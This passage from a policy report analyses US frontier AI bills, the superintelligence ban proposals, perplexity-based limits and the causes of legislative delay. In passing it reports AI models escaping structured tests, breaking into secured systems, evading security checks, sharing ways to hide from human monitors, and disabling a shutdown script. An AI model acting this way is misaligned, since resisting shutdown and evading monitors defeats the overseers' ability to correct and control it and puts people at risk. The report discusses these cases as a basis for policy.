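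Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received written reasons and had a right to see the evidence. But it could not have challenged a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary had issued a final one. The government could therefore suspend a model for up to 45 days and let the order expire without having to defend it in court on other grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, well within that limit.

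The trigger is also loosely worded. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself could be years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but it would be better for Congress to clarify the definition before the first emergency.

No federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to prevent improvised orders, but it might not have stopped the June letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave foreign military intelligence as his reason for the letter, and a future secretary could do the same and argue that the clause did not apply.

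### Preemption and Trahan's revision

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The same clause would also bar states from enforcing existing laws that impose such obligations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI.

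The July clause is narrower than the June draft, which according to Saxena would also have covered California's laws on disclosing training data and watermarking. But the June freeze would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the July clause has no end date. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, had worried about the draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the narrower preemption and called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

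The clause would displace state laws as soon as the bill was enacted, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. A company in San Francisco could therefore go for months without a binding duty to have a safety framework. Congress could easily avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the corresponding federal duty began.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Politico reported that the new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast noted on 29 November that the full text was still unavailable.

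Obernolte's reluctance is understandable, because his announcement of the original bill, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, promised a uniform national standard, and a floor gives up most of that uniformity. Trahan has had less reason to compromise since the election, because her party will control the House in January.

The duties on self-improvement would address the main worry of the employees who signed the July appeal. The original bill already requires large developers to send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But a company could describe those risks without revealing how much of its research is now done by AI.

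A milder bill by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have CAISI track self-improving AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much work AI completed without human review. The evaluators would also test whether new models could do AI research on their own. Harrigan's office stressed that companies could decline to take part. A voluntary system would probably work well with companies that already cooperate, but the government most needs information from companies that don't.

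### The rival bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal checks before the FRONTIER Act. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part. Government testers would not depend on developers for their next contract, but the department would have to hire the same scarce experts.

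Two newer House proposals also have sponsors from both parties. The SAFE AI Act, by Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is so far only an outline, presented in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal of the same name. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

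| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | SAFE AI Act outline | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | H.R. 9925, in committee | Outline of 19 November; sponsors still writing the bill | H.R. 9917, in committee |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations | Frontier models | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
| Main duties | Safety framework, audits, licensed verifiers | Safety framework, transparency, outside checks | Ability to stop or shut down the system |
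| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Required | Within 15 days; excludes structured testing |
| Emergency power | Commerce secretary | Yes, for serious and immediate danger | Department of Homeland Security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order | Civil penalties | $2 million a day; $20 million for breaching an emergency order |
| State laws | No new duties in three areas | States may go further | Lieu opposes a federal ceiling |

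The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the July break-in. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's models escaped from a structured test, and one of them was an unreleased prototype. Congress could close this gap the same way the EU could close its own, by ending the testing exclusion once a model leaves the test.

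The revenue test is another weak point. If a "system" means a single model, a new model would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the law would not cover it in its first months on the market. Companies often replace their best models within a year, so the newest and most capable ones would regularly be exempt. The bill would work better if regulators treated a whole series of models as one system.

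The SAFE AI Act has no published text, but one of its sponsors, Maloy, is a Republican who supports federal safety duties and wants to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. This suggests that a federal floor can win at least some Republican votes, even if not Obernolte's.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants a much stricter system modelled on the licensing of national banks. Under a framework she released on 1 October, AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to do business, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Congress has not yet passed a law requiring these companies to report their accidents, so it is unlikely to start licensing each of them.

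### Prospects in the next Congress

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. But lawmakers still disagree on whether to override state laws and on which core ideas belong in a final bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Purser told AP that public interest and new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

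The next Congress may also face the committee problem that broke up the June draft. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the panel to protect their authority. A single panel could handle a broad bill without sending it to eight committees, but the chairs of those committees would have to give up influence over AI policy.

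President Trump is a bigger obstacle. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan agreement but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In February the White House told Utah's legislators that a frontier bill there was "unfixable", although the bill required little more than published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would go much further. Trump might find it easier to sign with a prominent Republican's name on it, so Trahan still has a reason to keep Obernolte on the bill.

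## Proposals to limit or ban systems beyond human level

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid developers to build models beyond a certain level of capability, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them build ever more capable models as long as they managed the risks. Superintelligence usually means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the superintelligence bill on 23 September 2026. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI proposed a looser limit that companies would agree on and could raise over time.

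### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The bill combines a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence with a temporary pause. The sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

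The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a model review process. The EU uses the same threshold but requires developers that cross it to test and report, whereas the bill would require them to stop. The pause would cover even a new model the size of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and small and specialised ones would indeed be unaffected.

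After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This would be a licensing system. The department would also monitor frontier systems from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

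People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that would dissolve the company and permanently end its business. That would deter a large developer far more than the FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day, but officials might hesitate to use such a severe penalty against a company whose products millions of people rely on.

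The Senate version, S. 5493, and the House version, H.R. 10538, are still in committee and will lapse on 3 January. The sponsors could reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities, but the bills would still need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

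### Whether present models already have the listed abilities

The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day they announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Since that term normally means roughly human-level ability, the first definition might have banned a product already on sale.

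The later definition requires AI to exceed humans across most domains, but the sponsors' announcement doesn't specify which humans. A leading model already beats the average adult in most written examinations, but it doesn't beat the best specialist in every subject. A court that compared AI with the average adult might find that superintelligence already exists, while one that compared it with the best specialists would probably find that it doesn't.

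The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Crowell & Moring lists three other abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call's reading fits the sponsors' announcement better, in which the department would remove dangerous abilities from some systems but destroy superintelligence. The table assesses present models on all six abilities.

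| Ability | Evidence | Do present models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research | METR found that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research | Yes |
| Entering secured systems without permission | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did so during tests | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents evaded security checks and shared ways to hide from human monitors | Very probably |
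| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic could not rule out help with such weapons for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 | Possibly, without safeguards |
| Running on when a person tries to shut it down | In 2025 tests by the nonprofit Palisade Research, an OpenAI model sometimes disabled a shutdown script | In some tests |
| Modifying its own functions | Models write code for the software that runs them, but no developer has reported one retraining itself unasked | Depends on the wording |

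If having one of these abilities were enough, the bill would already ban several commercial models. Crowell & Moring describes the research criterion as the ability to accelerate AI research, which current models have. Casar described the target more narrowly, as AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input, which no company has shown its models can do.

Some of the abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can break into a server can usually find the flaws that the server's owner needs to repair, as Mythos did thousands of times. A filter can block attackers' requests, but the ability remains in the weights. If the law applied to what a model can do rather than what it does for customers, a good filter would not make the model legal.

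### The Khanna and El-Sayed plans

Two other Democrats want to restrict recursive self-improvement directly. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, would ban it along with superintelligence. His framework would also create an independent safety agency and require companies to report breaches.

Representative Ro Khanna of California, a co-sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Khanna would also make it a crime to deploy a model that destroys civilian populations, and would punish company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

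These plans focus on how AI might become superintelligent, so officials could act before it did. But AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and legislators would have to decide how much it may do. Khanna's penalty for disabling safeguards would also need an exception for authorised tests.

### The companies' proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development and warned that advances could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control their systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are fairly short, as one would expect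 from companies that worry about being overtaken.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each limit. The requirements at the first limit would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

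Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that has the goals its developers intended, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Sanders gives a similar reason for a ban, but he would forbid superintelligence permanently, while OpenAI would let developers build it in steps. Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit and proposed no regulator or penalty. On the same day, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

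### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity for industry-wide limits a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p1 to pn, then

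perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn))^(1/n)

Suppose that a text has four tokens and that model A gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, model A was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Model B gave every token a probability of 1/2:

perplexity of B = (2 × 2 × 2 × 2)^(1/4) = 2

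Lower perplexity means better prediction, so model B is the better predictor, and a limit would set a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 3, the developer of model A could continue, but the developer of model B would first have to show that people could monitor that model.

Perplexity has an advantage over a compute threshold because it reflects improvements in algorithms. It could therefore identify a capable model trained with little computation, including the many 2026 Claude models that stayed below 10^26 operations. It is also easy to measure and produces a single number.

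The rules would have to specify the test text and the unit of measurement, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability, 1/2^50, to a passage. The one that divides it into 25 tokens has a perplexity of 2^(50/25) = 4, and the one that divides it into 20 has a perplexity of 2^(50/20), or about 5.7. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this problem.

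Comparing models with people is harder. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models were already better than humans at predicting the next token. By this measure, AI passed human level years before it was called superintelligent. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can be used to rank models, but not to tell how far a model exceeds a person at science or persuasion.

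Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at coding without making it better at predicting novels or news articles.

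A company could game the measure by leaving the kinds of text that the test uses out of training, and so report a worse score than is normal for a model of that ability. An inspector might notice, but only with access to the training data.

The most serious problem with a perplexity limit is probably its effect on training. Companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning without reaching the limit. Models trained to succeed at tasks sometimes learn to cheat, so the limit could encourage training that makes models harder to monitor.

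OpenAI proposed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", which partly addresses the problem that perplexity can miss ability gained in later training. The other evaluations would have to detect most of that ability, which is the harder task. Perplexity looks useful as an early warning but inadequate as the only legal limit.

### Whether to have a limit at all

Sanders argues that if AI companies admit they are losing control of their systems, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced ones. One reply is that better procedures could prevent the ordinary mistakes that led to the July break-ins. This applies best to models that people can still follow, but OpenAI writes that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Nobody has demonstrated a reliable way to control a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

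The other main argument for a ban is that human extinction would be permanent, whereas Congress could repeal a ban that proved too cautious. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

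Delay can also do permanent harm, because patients may die before a better treatment arrives. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake". In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he wrote that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replied to such worries that he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would leave many systems alone. Castro's objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because a pause at 10^25 operations would stop work on many general models that researchers could use, even if none were close to superintelligent.

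Trump's objection is foreign competition. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said in September, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, the country could pause briefly and stay ahead, but a permanent ban would eventually erase any lead. Winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control the result, since an uncontrolled American superintelligence could be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls, but the domestic ban would not depend on either.

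The definition is also vague for a law that carries prison sentences. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". OpenAI concedes that any shared standard will require some judgment. Relying on judgment may be acceptable in a standard that companies discuss with each other, but American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The new department could reduce the problem by publishing specific tests and telling companies in advance whether a planned model would be legal.

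### Checking compliance abroad

Steinhauser has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and Khanna wants an agreement on basic inspections. Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what they were being used for and test the resulting models.

Finding the chips is the most practical part, since very few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Governments could register each chip at the factory and check where it went. How well this worked would depend on the size of the training run. An Nvidia H100 chip, first sold in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful training operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a run of 10^25 operations would need

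10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3,200 chips

A country with hundreds of thousands of chips could easily hide 3,200 in an ordinary data centre. A training run of 10^27 operations would need about 320,000 chips and a power supply that satellites and electricity records would probably reveal. A high international limit is therefore easier to check than a low one. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a limit that inspectors can enforce today may miss dangerous models later.

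Knowing where chips are doesn't show whether they are being used to train a model or to run one for customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could check these records by repeating a small sample of the steps. This might reveal a prohibited training run without inspectors watching all of it, but governments would have to trust the chips' security and the inspectors' discretion.

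Inspectors would need access to the finished model to check a limit on its ability or perplexity. A government could show them a weaker version, so they would need a way to link the model they tested to the training records. They would also need access to internal models, which may never be sold.

The United States would have to accept the same inspections, which would allow foreign inspectors near its companies' most valuable secrets and perhaps near systems its armed forces use. In September, technology executives urged the United Nations to act on AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). In his speech there, Trump opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

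## What has delayed binding rules: the cases compared

The superintelligence ban is one of many frontier AI proposals that Congress has not passed. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their outline for a licensing law in September 2023, and 39 months later the United States still has no federal frontier law. California took about 19 months, including a veto, to go from introducing its first frontier bill to signing SB 53. The EU was slower than California, but its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

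All three legislatures faced the same models and largely the same companies. A cause that affected them equally might explain why frontier laws came late or have gaps, but it can't explain why only Congress has passed none.

### Technology that moves faster than law

The most familiar explanation is that technology changes faster than legislators can respond. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls this the pacing problem. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address a technology as it was at one moment, when it is already changing. This can leave a country with outdated rules or none.

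The test escapes of July 2026 fit this explanation best. California's frontier AI law was less than a year old, and its definition of an incident very probably did not cover the escapes.

The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law, explains the gaps in frontier AI laws better than it explains the lack of a federal law in the United States. EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act while they were still negotiating it, and Congress has also had up-to-date bills, including the FRONTIER Act.

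David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. The superintelligence ban illustrates the early ignorance, because its sponsors are trying to define something nobody has built and had to rewrite their definition within three weeks.

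The June export order is a partial counterexample to the claim that governments lose their power later. Officials quickly got two commercial models switched off, though this would not have worked if Anthropic had published the weights.

### The number of places where a bill can die

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the law. His theory predicts that change becomes harder as veto players multiply and as their preferences move further apart. Suppose a bill needs a committee chair, the House leadership, 60 senators and the president, and each has an independent 70% chance of agreeing:

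0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The bill would have about a one-in-four chance of passing if the decisions were independent, even though each of those who must approve it would probably support it. In practice the decisions are linked, because a president's support usually wins over members of the same party, and Trump's opposition makes Republicans less likely to support the bill.

Bills often die without a vote. The majority party's committee chairs control hearings and usually the power to issue subpoenas, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). In an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only Johnson could do so. The Democrats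 could send OpenAI questions but could not make its executives testify.

The FRONTIER Act best supports this explanation, because its sponsors had to break up a draft that would have gone to as many as eight committees. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said in June that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The House science committee also has a claim to AI legislation. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* calls it "an unavoidable venue" for major technology bills, and Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair it, lists AI among her priorities.

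The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the main case against explaining delay by the number of participants. France, Germany and Italy opposed the rules, but a government isn't a veto player if the others can outvote it.

Congress can also move quickly when enough members agree. In September 2026 senators introduced a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring. Veto points make a federal AI law harder to pass, but they also protect existing state laws, since Republican leaders had to get preemption through the same Senate.

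### Organised companies and a scattered public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. In a large group, everyone can leave the work to someone else. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 260 million adults. The benefits of $2.6 billion would be well above the costs of $1 billion, but each developer would have a good reason to hire lobbyists to oppose the rule, and few adults would campaign for it to gain $10.

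The best evidence that industry lobbying has delayed binding rules comes from the states. Large companies opposed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, and lobbying weakened SB 53. The evidence from Washington is less clear. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission received unusually large support from AI investors, executives and super PACs. Yet the commission's leaders rejected the June draft, which would have given the industry three years without new state rules on building AI. Donors may also choose politicians who already agree with them.

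Preemption is the strongest case against Olson's explanation, because companies and their allies wanted it and have failed to get it since 2025. They also disagree among themselves. Anthropic has paid for campaigns that OpenAI's president has paid to defeat. The public's side has become better organised too. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, two days after the midterm elections, more than 50 groups asked Democratic leaders to choose committee chairs who would support binding rules, oppose preemption and refuse money from technology super PACs.

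Olson's theory helps to explain why Americans have organised faster against data centres than for model safety. A data centre raises fears about power and water in a particular town, where residents know they could be affected and can meet, whereas the future victims of an escaped model don't know who they are. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count in which voters sided against the industry on all but one of 41 local measures to restrict data centres.

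### Competition with China

A government may hesitate to regulate its AI developers if it expects a rival country to let its own developers go ahead. The same kind of race, between two firms, came up in the argument over the July appeal. Obernolte told a House hearing in January that a federal framework must keep the United States ahead and that China's Communist Party was seeking to undermine its lead, according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*.

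The appeal supports this explanation. Its signatories asked for international tools rather than an American law, partly because no country wants to slow down alone.

By contrast, worry about Chinese military intelligence was reportedly one reason for the June export order, which restricted two of the best American models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network similarly warned legislators that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security, according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

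Competition with China is a plausible reason to oppose a long pause or a ban, but a poor reason to oppose incident reports, which take developers little time. Requiring developers to tell the government when model weights are stolen would probably help the United States stay ahead of China.

### Expertise and disputed evidence

Askland argues that the law can't apply its principles to a problem without understanding the facts. Legislators who can't judge between disagreeing experts have a reason to wait. They also have many subjects to learn about. At the April meeting that AP described, members of one House subcommittee asked about chatbots handling government data, pornographic images, military decisions, energy use and whether the country was "engineering our own destruction". One member, Maxwell Frost of Florida, said he had no faith in Congress to adopt sensible safeguards.

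The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules fits this explanation best, because experts had not finished the technical standards and some governments had not appointed the authorities to apply the rules.

The test escapes are evidence against the explanation that uncertainty about the risks caused the delay. The companies confirmed the break-ins, so the basic facts were not in dispute, yet Congress had not voted on the FRONTIER Act by 5 December. Four months is a short time to pass a major law, but legislators can require companies to report accidents without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

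Congress has started to fill the gap in its own knowledge. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

### Promises and orders in place of a law

A public promise or an executive order lets politicians show that they have responded to an accident, which may reduce pressure for a law. Companies may also act to reduce that pressure. In a model by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, 2000), firms voluntarily cut pollution just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a stricter law. The public may still gain, because pollution falls somewhat without the cost of a political fight.

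The White House accord is the clearest example. It came two months after the test escapes, and Speaker Johnson used the occasion to call the House task force's proposals obsolete. But Trump already opposed regulation, so the accord may be more a result of that opposition than a cause of delay.

Voluntary measures can also prepare the way for a law. California's legislators made companies' existing safety frameworks compulsory, which was easier than devising new ones. The federal accord could serve the same purpose, since its text allows for later legislation.

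### Supporters who disagree about state laws

People who want federal safety rules may still prefer no law to one that overrides state laws. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen explain how such a dispute can last even when everyone would gain from settling it. They studied governments that put off repairing their finances while rival groups argued over who should pay, each holding out in the hope that the other would give in first.

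The same reasoning applies to preemption. Suppose supporters of a federal floor value a law with a floor at 10 and a law with a ceiling at 4, and a year's delay costs them 1. They can accept a ceiling now or hold out for a year, with a chance p of getting a floor and the ceiling still available if they fail. Holding out is better if

10p + 4(1 − p) − 1 > 4, which means p > 1/6.

A 17% chance of winning is enough to make them wait. Supporters of a ceiling can make the same calculation, so both sides may hold out even though each would prefer either law to no law.

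The repeated attempts at preemption are the best evidence for this explanation. Roll Call reports that the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the preemption clause in the June draft. Industry groups also disliked the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren objected to overriding the states "while we twiddle our thumbs here in Congress".

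Delay can happen without such a dispute. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules even though the Act already applies in every member state.

### What the public wanted

In a September 2026 poll of US adults by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar share, 63%, from a February survey in which another 16% were unsure.

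People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a law. Between February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked more directly whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of the 1,330 adult citizens surveyed, 65% said too little, as did majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Congress had broad public support for acting on AI at least three years ago. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In another survey for the institute that September, 63% said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

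This support did not produce a law partly because voters disagreed about who should act. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters in which eight in ten favoured careful development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% the states and 24% Congress.

Many people also want things that are hard to combine. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), people wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could therefore vote either way on a pause and claim to be following public opinion.

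Neither party could expect much credit for acting on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue. Until recently, members of Congress could also ignore AI without much fear of losing an election, because people who think it is moving too fast may still base their vote on prices or immigration.

That may be changing. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe the issue as AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. The difference matters because a voter who is angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on how companies should test their models.

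Other surveys suggest the effect may have been smaller. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. In a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The election gave legislators a strong reason to act on AI, but little evidence of what voters thought about frontier safety rules.

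### The 2026 midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The House Democrats who had to ask Johnson for hearings in August will be able to hold hearings themselves when their party takes control on 3 January 2027.

Democrats will still need some Republican votes to pass a frontier AI law, and many more if Trump vetoes it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump might hesitate to veto the law, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

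Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. In a letter of 19 November, Colorado senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was running for Senate Democratic leader, preferred a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026). Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December, and he has not said whether he wants a new committee.

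Senators who lead existing committees are wary of creating a new one for AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, who will chair the finance committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of the commerce committee, said taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

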